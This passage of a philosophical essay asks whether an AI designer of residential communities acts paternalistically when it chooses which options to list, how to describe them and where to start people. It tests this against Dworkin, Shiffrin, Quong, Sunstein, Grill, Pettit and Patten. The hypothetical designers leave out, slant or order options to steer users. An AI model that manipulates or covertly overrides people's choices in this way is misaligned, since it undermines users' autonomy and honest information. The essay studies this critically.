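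Those gains are large, although they come from applying the algorithm to past records. They also show that such a system is likely to pursue outcomes that are well recorded, since the researchers had good data on who found a job and much less on who was lonely. The designer would have to decide what counts as suiting Ana, and she might read its answer as expert advice about who she is. Sunstein favours personalised defaults in many settings but warns that they can narrow people's lives, since a default based on what someone has liked so far gives her no reason to discover anything else.

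People are also less likely to notice a mistake when everyone has a different default. If the designer starts everybody in Stonebridge and it is a poor choice, thousands of people have the same complaint and can compare notes. With different defaults, each unhappy person may think that she is the problem.

### Trying several places, or drawing lots

A rotating trial would have people live in several communities before settling in one. If attachment grows by half a unit a year, six months in each of four communities would build up only 0.25 units in each, so no community would gain much of an advantage by coming first. This is probably the best arrangement for a young adult with no ties, but it is much worse for a family with children at school. Short stays also favour communities that make a good first impression. Some communities wouldn't want a stream of visitors, and the designer would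 still choose which four to include.

If a lottery decided where people started, the designer couldn't steer Ana to Stonebridge, and she would have no reason to take her placement as advice. A lottery would also produce unusually good evidence. If many more people left Stonebridge than W after being placed there by chance, the difference couldn't be due to the sort of people each place attracts. But a lottery would put some atheists in monasteries, and they would bear the burden of moving out. In the example, a designer that cared about Ana would have started her in W, which a lottery would usually fail to do. A lottery would be more acceptable if people first ruled out the places where they couldn't bear to live, and if moving were free for the first few years, before they became attached to where they were.

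None of these arrangements does much for someone like Dina. A newborn can't choose, and few people would take a baby from her parents to give her a better-matched village or a fair draw, so in practice her parents' community is her default. Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu suggested a "restart" for Swedish savers, since many had ignored their pensions for nearly two decades. A framework could do something similar by asking everyone at eighteen, and perhaps every ten years after that, where they would like to live. This would reach people who had never thought about it. But Dina might think hard about the question and still want to stay in Stonebridge, after eighteen years of becoming attached to it.

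## Whether designing the menu counts as paternalism

Ana loses 3 if the designer leaves W off her menu or describes W in a way that puts her off, and she may lose 4 if it starts her in Stonebridge. These losses don't show that the designer has been paternalistic, because greed or neglect can cause them as well as misplaced kindness. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, explains paternalism as acting for another person's good without her consent, as parents do for children. He thinks it is controversial because it pursues a kind aim by coercive means. The designer coerces nobody, so it can be paternalistic only if paternalism can exist without coercion.

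### Three definitions

Gerald Dworkin gives the best-known definition of paternalism in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*. He counts an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, lacks her consent, and is motivated only by the belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

Seana Shiffrin dropped the requirement of interference in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). For her, paternalism means substituting one's own judgment or action for another person's, on a matter properly under that person's control, because one regards one's own judgment as better. In one of her examples, somebody asks a friend for help building a set of shelves. The friend is being paternalistic if he refuses because he thinks the other person relies on help too much and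 ought to learn, but not if he refuses because he feels taken advantage of. Neither refusal takes away any liberty, since nobody had a right to his help.

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism depends on a low opinion of the other person's judgment. Someone acts paternalistically if he tries to improve another person's welfare or interests in a decision she faces, and does so because he doubts that she would decide well even with the relevant information. Quong thinks that when paternalism is wrong, it is wrong because it treats an adult as less able to run her own life than she is.

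### Applying them to the designer

Dworkin's condition about interference is hard to apply to a community that is missing from the menu. He raises two awkward cases himself. In one, a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money leaves that child's share to another child, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. In the other, a wife hides her sleeping pills from her husband, who may be suicidal, and Dworkin leaves open whether she has limited his liberty or autonomy.

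If nobody has founded W and the designer declines to found it, the designer's position is much like the father's. If W already exists and has room, leaving it off the menu is more like hiding the pills. It may be an even clearer case of interference, because Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as plain interference. But that depends on whether Ana has a right to hear about W, which is a moral question. Dworkin concedes that if applying a concept means answering such questions, the concept is not purely descriptive.

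Shiffrin's definition avoids the difficulty. A designer that won't offer W because it trusts its own view of Ana's good over hers is behaving like the friend who thinks people should build their own shelves. On Quong's definition, it matters that the designer left W out when it could have listed it with a warning. If it expected Ana to turn W down once she knew the risks, it could have told her about them. It may have left W out to save her some reading, which would not insult her. Otherwise, it presumably expected her to choose W even knowing the risks, and thought she would be wrong to do so.

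Consent can change whether designing the menu counts as paternalism. A person who doesn't know what is being done to her hasn't consented to it, but Ana could consent in advance by asking the designer to leave out places that would be bad for her. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", where people authorise an AI to help them live up to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals. The two are easy to confuse in practice. For example, a designer might treat a request for a short list as permission to remove whatever it disapproves of.

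Dworkin's definition gives clear answers about descriptions only at the extremes. He counts lying as interference, since a lie can make an option harder to take while concealing the difficulty, but he thinks a warning on a cigarette packet interferes with nobody. The unflattering account of Aldermoor falls between these cases. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that includes interfering with someone's decision-making as well as limiting her liberty, which would cover a slanted account more easily. Quong's view seems the most useful here. A designer that tells Ana about the savings rule supplies a fact she lacks, but one that words everything to put her off, for her own sake, apparently doesn't trust her to weigh the facts.

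A default is usually the mildest case. If Ana needs a bed tonight and the designer puts her in Stonebridge, it has not judged her ability to choose. If it asked her first and she told it to decide, she has consented. But if it could have asked and didn't because it thought its answer would be better than hers, it acted paternalistically by Shiffrin's definition and probably by Quong's. Omitting a default can also be paternalistic, given Sunstein's point about making people choose.

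### Five designers, one missing community

Suppose W is a possible community on a cold island, where a few hundred people would fish from small boats, refuse most modern medicine and spend their evenings drinking. Five designers each leave it off Ana's menu.

The Guardian thinks the islanders would die young and regret coming. The Constable thinks unvaccinated sailors would carry diseases to nearby ports. The Grocer calculates that W needs a hundred people, and he expects only sixty. The Critic accepts that the islanders would be happy and do no harm, but thinks that fishing and drinking is no way for a human being to spend a life. The Landlord belongs to a company that earns a fee for everyone who moves to X.

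| Designer | Paternalist for Dworkin? | For Shiffrin? | For Quong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Yes, if the omission is interference | Yes | Yes, if it thinks informed people would still choose W |
| Constable | No | No | No |
| Grocer | No | No | No |
| Critic | Only if it acts for the islanders' good and the omission is interference | Yes | Only if it acts for the islanders' good and distrusts their choice |
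| Landlord | No | No | No |

The definitions differ most over whether the Critic is a paternalist. Dworkin separates moral paternalism, which protects a person from the damage that a bad life does to her, from legal moralism, which forbids conduct simply because it is wrong or degrading. His example is dwarf tossing, which someone might want to ban even if the dwarfs consent, wear padding and aren't harmed. If the Critic thinks that the island would make Ana's life worse by coarsening her, it is a moral paternalist. If it just thinks such a place shouldn't exist, it isn't acting for her good, so it isn't a paternalist by Dworkin's or Quong's definition. It still is by Shiffrin's, because how Ana spends her evenings is her business and the Critic has put its own judgment ahead of hers.

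The Constable is not a paternalist as long as the harm is really other people's business. But suppose it left W out because Ana's mother would be heartbroken if Ana moved so far away. The harm would fall on her mother, but Ana is a grown woman and may decide for herself how much weight to give her mother's feelings about where she lives. On Shiffrin's definition, the Constable would then be a paternalist, even though it isn't thinking of Ana's good. The Grocer only counts how many people would say yes. If it had instead left W out because it expected a hundred people to say yes and most of them to regret it, it would be a Guardian.

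Shiffrin developed her definition partly to defend courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. She argued that a court may be refusing to help the stronger party exploit the weaker one, rather than protecting the weaker party from her own bad decision. A designer could refuse on the same grounds to recruit for Aldermoor, whose elders keep the savings of anyone who leaves. So a designer can leave harsh communities off the menu without having a low opinion of the people who might have joined them.

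Ana loses 3 whichever designer she has, and she can't tell from the menu which one it is. The designer's reason for leaving out W affects what would put things right, though she might reasonably say it makes no difference to her. The Constable should list W if the islanders agree to vaccination, and the Grocer should list it if forty more people turn up. The Guardian might not list it even if Ana had read every word about the island and still wanted to go. The Landlord is probably the worst of the five and isn't a paternalist on any of the definitions, so showing that a designer isn't paternalist does little to show that it's a good one.

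The test also assumes that each designer has one reason and that it can be discovered. Dworkin asks what to say about a law that legislators passed for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough, and an AI's omissions could easily raise the same problem. It is also unclear whose reason counts. *The autonomous choice architect* (Mills, 2022) argues that humans, especially those who program AI systems, remain responsible for how these systems influence people. If a company trained its designer to maximise life expectancy, the designer might drop W without any opinion of Ana, and the paternalists would be the people who chose that goal.

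### Libertarian paternalism

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's libertarian paternalism is the best-known attempt to do people good without overruling them. It aims to make people better off "as judged by themselves", a phrase from their book *Nudge* that Grill (2014) quotes in *Expanding the Nudge*. If Ana wants quiet but keeps choosing noisy towns because they are fun on a short visit, the designer may help her find quiet, but it may not decide that she would be better off with noise. Thaler and Sunstein's method is the nudge, which a person who disagrees can easily ignore.

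Libertarian paternalism is attractive because a nudge can do a lot for people who are busy or confused, and even a mistaken one does little harm to people who know what they want. Since the layout of a choice will influence people anyway, Thaler and Sunstein think it may as well help them. Dworkin doubts that the policy is paternalistic by his own definition, because a nudge needn't interfere with liberty or autonomy. He thinks we could replace "paternalism" in the name with "benevolence" and lose nothing important.

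A designer that controls which communities exist can't easily meet either half of the standard. Ana lives in X, knows only X and V, and judges that she is well off. She is right as far as she knows, so by her own judgment the designer has served her well. If the standard is instead the judgment she would make knowing about W, someone has to estimate that judgment, and the Guardian's estimate is what she would want to dispute.

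There is no easy opt-out, either. Anyone who rejects a default pension fund can pick another from the list, but the only way to opt out of an omission is to found the missing community. Founding W would use up 2.5 of the 3 that Ana stands to gain. Leaving W out is close to a nudge only if founding it would use up almost none of that gain.

Researchers sometimes describe selection as nudging. Mills cites Facebook's news feed, which picked about 300 posts a day for the average user out of some 1,500. Calling this a nudge seems fair if the user can still find the other 1,200 by visiting her friends' pages. A short list of communities is a nudge in the same sense if Ana can search the full catalogue. It is different if the designer keeps a community out of the catalogue, because then Ana can't find it by searching.

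### Designing what people choose from

Grill accepts that leaving options out goes beyond nudging, but thinks it can be justified in the same way. He uses "jolting" to mean designing the content of a choice instead of its presentation. As a graduate student in Stockholm, he often bought sweets from machines in his underground station and regretted it more than when he bought them at a kiosk. For the most part he wished the machines weren't there. Not installing them would have been a jolt, while moving the sweets to the bottom row would have been a nudge.

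Grill then imagines a canteen with six desserts, from A, the healthiest, to F, the least healthy. One customer always takes F. If the manager adds an obviously dreadful seventh dessert, she thinks about her health and takes D. If he stops serving A and B, she takes C, because she likes the least unhealthy dessert that isn't too dull. If he stops serving F, its smell no longer tempts her and she takes B. Grill invents this psychology to illustrate how changing what is available can alter what people want as well as what they can have. He also objects to the word "removing". The six desserts may be only what the current supplier happened to stock, so he prefers "non-inclusion".

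On this view, the designer has removed nothing from Ana if W was never available. Grill thinks we should respect the preferences people actually have, including preferences about the menu itself, but not those they would have had with some other menu. If someone misses an absent option, this "lack-of-option regret", as he calls it, is a reason to provide the option, while a wish not to be tempted by it is a reason not to. So the designer has a reason to include W if Ana knows about it and wants it on the menu, but no such reason if she has never imagined such a place.

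That rule may be acceptable for desserts, since most people have eaten elsewhere and know roughly what the canteen is missing. But it is a poor rule for a designer that also controls what people know about other ways of living, because the better the designer conceals W, the less regret it has to respect. Grill limits jolting to legitimate aims and says that withholding an option people have a right to wrongs them, so he wouldn't have to approve of such a designer. But his account of preferences doesn't explain what is wrong with such a designer.

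Grill is more persuasive against the idea that easy opt-outs preserve freedom. Even small burdens count, and a person with unusual tastes may bear them every time an arrangement suits the typical person. He also shows that ease of opting out isn't all that matters. In one example, he compares two defaults for a hundred people. The first is easy to opt out of and 89 people do, but the other 11 stay in through inertia and risk serious harm. The second is hard to opt out of, and the one person who does is the only one at risk. The second default is too hard to leave to count as a nudge, but it looks like the better policy. A designer might likewise make it slow and awkward to join a really dangerous community without ruling it out. That is more paternalistic than a nudge, but it leaves Ana freer than omitting the community from the menu would.

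### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein has since applied his ideas to AI in *Brave new world?* (2025), which argues that "choice engines" powered by AI could make people considerably better off. A choice engine asks people about themselves and what they want, then recommends one or more options. Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and he was pleased with the eight breeds it suggested.

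Much of Sunstein's case rests on how badly uniform measures fit different people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people who already control their eating than on those who struggle with it. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. An AI could help those who need it and leave the rest alone. It could also counteract people's tendency to neglect their own future. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers valued a dollar of later fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents when buying. Someone choosing a community might similarly give too much weight to their first summer there.

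Sunstein notes that this is a mistake only if the buyer now and the driver in five years are the same person, and she should care equally about her interests at both times. He accepts both conditions. They are easy to accept for cars, but harder for a place like Aldermoor, which may change what Ana wants.

He grades choice engines by how paternalistic they are. One that only offers a menu, based on its information about the person, may not be paternalistic at all. A moderately paternalistic one puts obstacles in front of options it rates as unwise, such as extra clicks or a message asking whether the person is sure. A highly paternalistic one forbids everything except the option it rates best, or makes the others extremely hard to get.

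But Sunstein also writes, about employers offering a set of pension plans, that unsuitable options "should not be included". This is sensible for pensions, since nobody wants a plan with higher fees and lower returns. With communities, deciding what is unsuitable is most of what the Guardian and the Critic do. The Guardian drops W as unsuitable and then presents the rest neutrally, so on Sunstein's scale it might pass as not paternalistic. Yet Ana can't choose W, just as she couldn't if a highly paternalistic engine had excluded it. To grade a choice engine properly, one would have to consider how it arrived at the menu as well as what it does with the menu afterwards.

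Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity because people remain free to choose otherwise, though he recognizes that the engines might deceive people or serve whoever built them, and he wants legal safeguards. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to that paper, denies that an opt-out is enough. It draws on John Stuart Mill's claim that judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use. Someone who follows good recommendations for ten years can still reject them, but may no longer be able to tell when she should. The essay also asks who decides what she would choose if she were informed and unbiased. If the engine decides, it sets the standard by which it then reports that she is better off, and her tastes will come to match that standard as its advice shapes them.

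The argument about practice is weaker for communities than for everyday decisions, because few people move often enough to become good at choosing a community, with or without an AI. As evidence, the essay cites a study in which students did better on practice work with ChatGPT and then worse in exams without it. But an exam tests a skill that the practice was meant to build, and it isn't obvious that choosing a home does. The argument about standards still applies fully. If a designer both estimates what Ana would want on reflection and helps to form what she wants, neither the designer nor Ana has an independent check on that estimate.

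### Manipulation and perfectionism

The Landlord is not a paternalist, but if it described W as wet and lonely in order to fill X, Ana could fairly accuse it of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but on most accounts it involves influencing someone in a way that bypasses or takes advantage of her reasoning. The complaint is therefore about how the influence works, whatever its purpose. The Guardian could be a paternalist without manipulating anyone if it published a notice that it had left out a fishing island for people's own good. A designer would be doing both if it put W at the bottom of a long list because it thought Ana would be happier elsewhere.

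Ordinary opinion is an unreliable guide to where manipulation begins. Dworkin's entry reports experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum in which people on both the left and the right supported nudges illustrated with their own side's aims and objected to them when they were illustrated with the other side's. People may call the designer manipulative mainly when they dislike where it steers them.

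Perfectionism is the view that institutions may promote some ways of life because they are better than others, whatever people think of them. The Critic is a perfectionist, but the Guardian needn't be, since it may care only about whether the islanders would be sorry by their own standards. Raz's requirement that enough of a person's options be good is also perfectionist, although he means it to support the person's autonomy.

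Quong argues that perfectionist policies are usually also paternalistic. Suppose a government subsidises museums because art is good for people. Quong asks why citizens with a fair share of money wouldn't pay for museums themselves, and the likely answer is that the government expects them to spend it on something worse. On this argument, a designer could be paternalistic by adding a community to the menu, not just by leaving one out. But a designer might subsidise W just because its would-be founders are all waiting for one another, without thinking any less of their judgment.

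### The benevolent designer who could do otherwise

Now suppose the designer lists every community, describes each one fairly and starts people wherever they ask. None of the complaints so far applies to it. Republican political philosophers would still object, because the designer does all this by choice and nobody could stop it if it chose differently.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out the philosopher Philip Pettit's conditions for domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other is in a position to make. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives him an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he lives as he does only because his master allows it. For Pettit, a person is free only if the doors are open and there is "no doorkeeper who can close a door—or jam it, or conceal it" and suffer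 little for it. A designer largely fits the description of such a doorkeeper, since it could close the door to W by dropping it from the menu, or conceal it with a dull description, and Ana would have no way to object.

Domination can change how people behave even if the dominating party never uses its power. Hamilton's example is a man shopping online for an engagement ring, who has to browse in private mode in case targeted advertisements spoil the surprise. Similarly, the people of W might drink less for fear of losing their place on the menu. Other communities would also change their behavior out of fear, and they might all grow more alike even if the designer never asked them to change.

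Republicans worry about power that the person subject to it can't control, so not every interference is domination. Pettit says that an alcoholic may thank someone for locking the drinks cupboard, and the same would be true of Ana if she asked the designer to hide certain communities and could change her mind.

Hamilton reports one reason for thinking that an AI couldn't dominate anybody. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that algorithms have no will, and that replacing officials with algorithms removes the discretion, moods and pride that make human rule arbitrary. They accept that an algorithm might just transmit the will of its creators, and claim only that automation could reduce domination under the right conditions. The argument suits a program that applies a published rule, such as Boston's list of schools. It is less convincing for a designer that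 acts on its own estimate of what each person would want. If such a designer has no will, then whoever can retrain it controls which options people have.

Another reply is that power wrongs nobody if it is never misused. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the idea that freedom is the absence of interference, argued in essays published in 2008 that another's power makes people less free to the extent that interference is likely. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the designer will drop W, which would leave Ana worse off by 3, her expected loss is 0.03. If there is no chance, she loses nothing, and it is hard to say what her complaint would be. Carter and Kramer's view can also explain the nervous islanders, who must behave to stay on the menu and so are not free to misbehave and stay on it.

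This seems right about the designer, which has done Ana no wrong. But she may still have a complaint against the people who set up the framework and made her choices depend on the designer's goodwill, much as a tenant could object to a lease that lets her landlord evict her at any time, even if he is too kind to do it. In practice the two sides will seldom disagree, because they differ only about a designer that is certain never to abuse its power, and nobody knows how to be certain of that.

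### What paternalism would remain

Some paternalism might remain even with a perfect right to leave. Here, *residual paternalism* means that a designer limits or steers a person's choice of where to live, for her own good, because it trusts its own judgment over the one she would reach with the facts in front of her. The term applies only if she did not ask the designer to do this and leaving cannot restore what she has lost without substantial sacrifice.

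The Guardian's omission of W is paternalism that remains despite exit rights, since Ana can leave X whenever she likes but can't reach W without paying 2.5. Understating W's attractions for her own good also qualifies, but a comforting lie about working hours at Aldermoor mostly doesn't, since leaving can largely correct it. Placing her in Stonebridge doesn't qualify at first if moving is free, but it may later if nobody asks what she wants before she becomes attached to the place. The Constable, the Grocer and the Landlord are not paternalists of any kind, and neither is a dominating designer that never uses its power.

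The strongest argument that no residual paternalism exists is that Ana can veto every community the designer offers. Ordinary paternalism overrules someone's decision, as when the law forbids a motorcyclist to ride without a helmet. Ana has never asked for W, so the designer has no decision of hers to overrule. She has no more right to be offered W than the child in Dworkin's example had to the father's money. A publisher that rejects a novel because it thinks the book would be bad for people may seem pompous, but it doesn't make readers less free. The designer's opinion of Ana may likewise be insulting, but on this argument it determines only what the designer does for her, not what she may do.

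This is nearly right when there are several designers. Readers can ignore a pompous publisher because there are others, and Ana could ignore a Guardian if another designer listed W or if she and her friends could easily found it themselves. The argument is much weaker if a single designer supplies all the communities and founding one is hard. The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model also had a veto, but they still ended up with budgets far larger than they wanted because the alternative was worse. Ana can refuse either X or V, but not both, because she has to live somewhere.

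## Whether any menu could be neutral

A defender of the designer could use this last fact as a defense. Ana has to live somewhere, so she has to start somewhere, and the list she chooses from has to be in some order. If the designer will influence her whatever it does, it seems odd to blame it for influencing her well.

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argued that employers and governments inevitably affect what people choose through defaults, framing and starting points, because people's preferences are often ill-formed. They held that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided". The same argument can be applied to an AI that designs a menu of communities.

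1. Every menu has contents, descriptions and a starting point.
2. These affect what people choose.
3. So whoever designs a menu will influence people's choices.
4. It is better to influence people for their good than to harm them or leave the effects to chance.
5. So the designer should aim at people's good.

In the standard illustration, from Thaler and Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism*, a cafeteria director finds out that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could arrange it to make them better off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether anyone would recommend either of the last two.

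### What can't be avoided

The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell replied in *Libertarian Paternalism Is an Oxymoron* (2005) that a layout influences people only as long as they let it. For example, wording options as gains or losses affects people less when they have to give reasons for their choice. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, answer him with a story in which Carolyn, a school cafeteria manager, puts up posters warning students how the layout may sway them. A student named Jeff reads the posters for several days and thinks about his lunch. When his exams approach, he stops noticing the posters and the layout affects him again, because nobody has enough attention to resist every influence all the time.

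That is a good answer about lunch, which Jeff chooses every school day. Ana might choose a community three times in her life and could spend a month on each decision. If she had to write down why she preferred X to W, their order on the list would probably matter less. So Mitchell's reply is stronger for communities than for cafeterias. But reflection won't help her choose a community she has never heard of. It also won't undo the effect of living in Stonebridge for two years, since by then she has friends there, and they are a good reason to stay.

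The argument also conflates influence with paternalism. Ivanković and Moles, who defend a version of the argument, distinguish the two. Carolyn could arrange the food to make the most money, or at random, and neither would be paternalistic. She could also avoid nudging anyone by moving the desserts to a distant part of the school, since reaching them would take too much trouble for the change to count as a nudge. The only thing she can't avoid is having some effect on what people eat, which nobody disputes. Till Grüne-Yanoff similarly argued that a government isn't acting paternalistically when it lays out choices if it has decided that it shouldn't use their layout to improve people's welfare.

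An essay in Cato Unbound accuses Sunstein and Thaler of using a framing effect themselves. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people tend to accept whatever formulation they are given, so readers who are told that paternalism is inevitable will ask only which kind to have. This criticism is a little unfair, because Sunstein and Thaler gave reasons for their claim. But the wording does matter, because "some influence is inevitable" is true and doesn't by itself justify anything the designer does.

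### The clerk and the designer

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accepted in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that people can't escape influence, but they denied that this makes deliberate steering unavoidable or harmless. Suppose Aldermoor is at the top of two lists. A clerk typed the first in the order the communities' letters arrived. The designer wrote the second after working out that Ana is lonely and never reads past the third entry. Ana may end up in Aldermoor either way, but only the designer has exercised power over her.

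Hausman and Welch thought that this sort of power could be worse than open coercion. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes a passage in which they compare a driver whom the law forces to wear a seat belt with a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has fewer options but still makes up his own mind, while the man brushing his teeth has lost some control over how he makes up his. They found it "alarmingly intrusive" to shape people's choices in this way, even for their own benefit. Still, they allowed that a nudge may leave a person's action no less her own if inertia or framing would have affected her anyway.

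The comparison is too harsh on most nudges, because anyone can see which community is at the top of a list. It is fairer when the designer has fitted the list to Ana's habits, since she can see the order but not the reason for it.

### Whose good, and which value

It's hard to deny that helping people is better than harming them, and usually better than leaving things to chance. But the cafeteria example makes helping look easier than it is. Nearly everyone agrees that heart disease is bad, so the director can move the fruit forward without a theory of the good life. The founders of Aldermoor and the fishermen of W disagree about what makes a life good, so the designer can't aim at Ana's good without taking a position on that question.

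In *Old wine in new casks* (2012), Grüne-Yanoff objected that libertarian paternalism limits people's freedom and justifies the limits by appeal to ideas of welfare that respect neither the subjectivity nor the variety of people's values. Sunstein and Thaler usually answer that people should be better off as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2024) acknowledges that this leaves open whether to use their judgment from before the nudge or after it. It is also unclear what the test means if the layout created the preference, which is close to the normal case for a designer of communities.

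A designer has to put the list in some order, and that order will influence people, but it doesn't follow that the designer should promote welfare. *Nudging for Equality* (Smith and McPherson 2014) points out that choices can also be designed to promote liberty or equality. Suppose one order would make Ana better off by 2 and do nothing for Dina, while another would help Ana by 0.5 and Dina by 1. A designer that cared about total welfare would use the first. If Dina were worse off to begin with, a designer that cared about equality might use the second.

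### One argument, three powers

Of the designer's three powers, the argument best supports the power to set starting points, because some people won't say where they want to live even when asked, and they have to live somewhere.

The argument is weaker for descriptions. Even a true account of Aldermoor has a slant, but the designer does not have to write every account Ana reads.

The argument that no menu could be neutral is weakest for the menu's contents. A telephone directory had to list plumbers in some order, and alphabetical order helped firms with names like AAA Plumbing. Any order would have favoured somebody, but nobody would have taken this as a reason to let the publisher decide which plumbers could stay in business. Similarly, a list of communities needs an order, but no single body needs exclusive power over which communities exist. Even if Ana sees only a short list, the designer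 can let other people add to the full catalogue behind it.

The cafeteria example obscures this because a cafeteria has a director whose job is to arrange the counter. Law & Liberty's *The Paternal State and the Police State* criticizes Sunstein and Thaler for ignoring competition between firms and treating private and public providers alike. The criticism is fair, since the director, like the pompous publisher, matters much less when people can go elsewhere. If she ran every cafeteria in the country, a customer could accept that each counter needs some arrangement and still ask why she should arrange them all.

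So the argument supports the designer least in choosing what goes on the menu, which is also where the right to leave protects Ana least.

### Three kinds of neutrality

The designer might be able to influence people without favouring any community over another, depending on what neutrality means. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes three kinds: neutrality in a policy's intentions, in its effects, and in the policy itself.

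A policy is neutral in its effects if it makes no way of life more or less successful than its rivals, whether success means having more followers or being easier to live by. Patten rejects this standard because almost nothing meets it. Even basic liberties hurt boring and unpopular ways of life, which would do better if people couldn't abandon them. The exit right fails too, since it hurts any community that people want to leave. A menu would also fail, because only one community can be at the top. The designer could give each community an equal share of time there, but a community that sounds appealing in one sentence would gain more from its turn than one that takes a page to explain. To measure the gain, someone would also need to know what people would have chosen without a menu, and nobody chooses a community without learning about the options somehow.

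Neutrality of aim is much easier to achieve. A policy has it if its purpose isn't to make some way of life more or less successful. Patten adds a related standard, that the justification for the policy shouldn't depend on which ways of life are better. He finds both standards too lenient. A government might establish the majority's religion only because this would make citizens more willing to obey the law. Its intentions would be neutral between religions, but most people would still say it was favouring one. The Landlord, who left W off the menu to earn fees from people moving to X, could likewise say that he has nothing against fishing and only wants the fees.

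Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which requires a government to be equally accommodating to each way of life, whatever the results. If it taxes the goods that one group uses at 15 per cent and another group's at 25 per cent, it treats them unequally, even if the difference doesn't change how many people belong to each. In another of his examples, a local authority opens a field to any team that signs up. Many people want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the softball players get a game and the cricketers never find enough players. The authority has treated both groups neutrally because it gave them the same right to the field.

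A menu could come fairly close to this. The designer could ask every community the same questions, print answers of the same length, list the communities in a new random order for each reader, and spend the same amount helping people move to each one. W might still fail because only sixty people wanted to go, but those sixty would be in the same position as the cricketers.

Patten thinks a state has no reason to be neutral towards people who would deny others a fair chance to live by their own values, so the designer would have to decide whether Aldermoor does that by keeping the savings of people who leave. He also thinks neutrality is important but that other considerations can outweigh it, and he doesn't claim to derive it from neutral premises. He bases it on the idea that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the way of life they actually value. That protects Ana better than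 Dina, who is still forming her values, perhaps partly from the menu.

Patten's case against favouring better ways of life also applies to gentle steering. Suppose 200 households in a fishing village share the £200,000 a year that it costs to maintain the harbour, so each pays £1,000. The designer thinks people would be happier elsewhere and puts the village at the bottom of every list. Over ten years, 80 households leave or die out and nobody replaces them. The other 120 now pay about £1,667 each, even though they ignored every nudge, because the nudges worked on other people. A nudge can therefore affect even people who know what they want.

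### Foreseeing and intending

Suppose the designer lists communities alphabetically to make them easy to search. The designer predicts that 300 of next year's 1,000 newcomers will choose Aldermoor, compared with 100 if the list ran from Z to A. It might say that the extra 200 are a side effect.

Philosophers often distinguish between what someone intends and what she foresees. A dentist who drills a tooth foresees that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain and would be glad if there were none. By that test, the extra 200 people are a side effect, provided the designer would keep the alphabetical order even if it gave Aldermoor no advantage.

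Ivanković and Moles argue that the distinction matters little when someone can reliably predict the effects of every layout. They compare Carolyn with "Naïve Bill", who has studied the subject for a week and knows only one trick. If Bill tries his trick on the customers, they have a fair complaint, because he could have chosen not to use it. Carolyn knows how the customers will respond to any layout, and she has to use one, so she can't be at fault just for choosing a layout whose effects she knows.

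In a sequel, angry customers get Carolyn sacked, and the remaining staff happen to put the food back almost exactly as she had it. Her successor, James, is just as expert. He sees how the layout will affect what people eat and leaves it alone. It would be strange if the customers could complain about Carolyn but not about James. On this view, control over people's behaviour comes partly from knowledge. Bill and Carolyn can both move the trays, but Bill controls what people eat only when he uses his one trick.

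For support, Ivanković and Moles cite an experiment by Joshua Knobe (2003). Participants read about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment, and who says he doesn't care about the environment. Most said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, most said he did not help it intentionally. I'd be cautious about this evidence, since the difference suggests that people call a side effect intentional when they want to blame someone for it.

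They require only rough prediction. Carolyn needs a fairly good idea of how a layout will shift her customers' choices as a group, but she can't say what any one of them will eat. A designer that could predict what Ana would do would easily meet this requirement. Unlike the clerk who typed the names in the order the letters arrived, it would know what effect the list was going to have, even if it copied his. So neutrality of aim would be a poor excuse for such a designer, which is answerable for the extra 200 people whether or not it wanted them in Aldermoor.

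The designer's intentions still help predict what it will do next. Suppose people's reading habits change, and the alphabetical list stops leading newcomers to Aldermoor. A designer that only wanted a searchable list would keep the alphabetical order, while one that wanted to fill Aldermoor would look for another order.

Ivanković and Moles say that the argument is neutral about which way to steer people. It shows that Carolyn does nothing wrong just by choosing a layout with its effects in mind, but her customers may still object to the effects she chose. The argument also assumes that she has the job. Ivanković and Moles consider keeping experts like her out of such jobs, but they doubt that anyone could enforce this as knowledge of behaviour spreads. Excluding experts might be easier with software, since a simple program with no information about anyone could order the list. But somebody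 would have to choose the program, and that person might know what effects it would have.

### Drawing lots

Ivanković and Moles have two doubts about making a menu neutral by drawing lots, so that the designer couldn't predict where Ana would go. Some things are hard to randomise, such as the layout of a park or the words a doctor uses to explain a diagnosis. And if the draw is completely random, nobody can veto a dangerous result. They give the example of a cafeteria that might prominently display food with added iron, which is good for most people but very harmful to those with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the body. If the manager rules out that layout, she is no longer leaving the design to chance, and she might as well rule out the useless layouts too.

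De Vries (2020) argues that states can't avoid giving some ways of life an advantage, and that attempts to even out the advantages fail to respect citizens as moral equals. But he accepts, under limited conditions, a form of neutrality based on lotteries.

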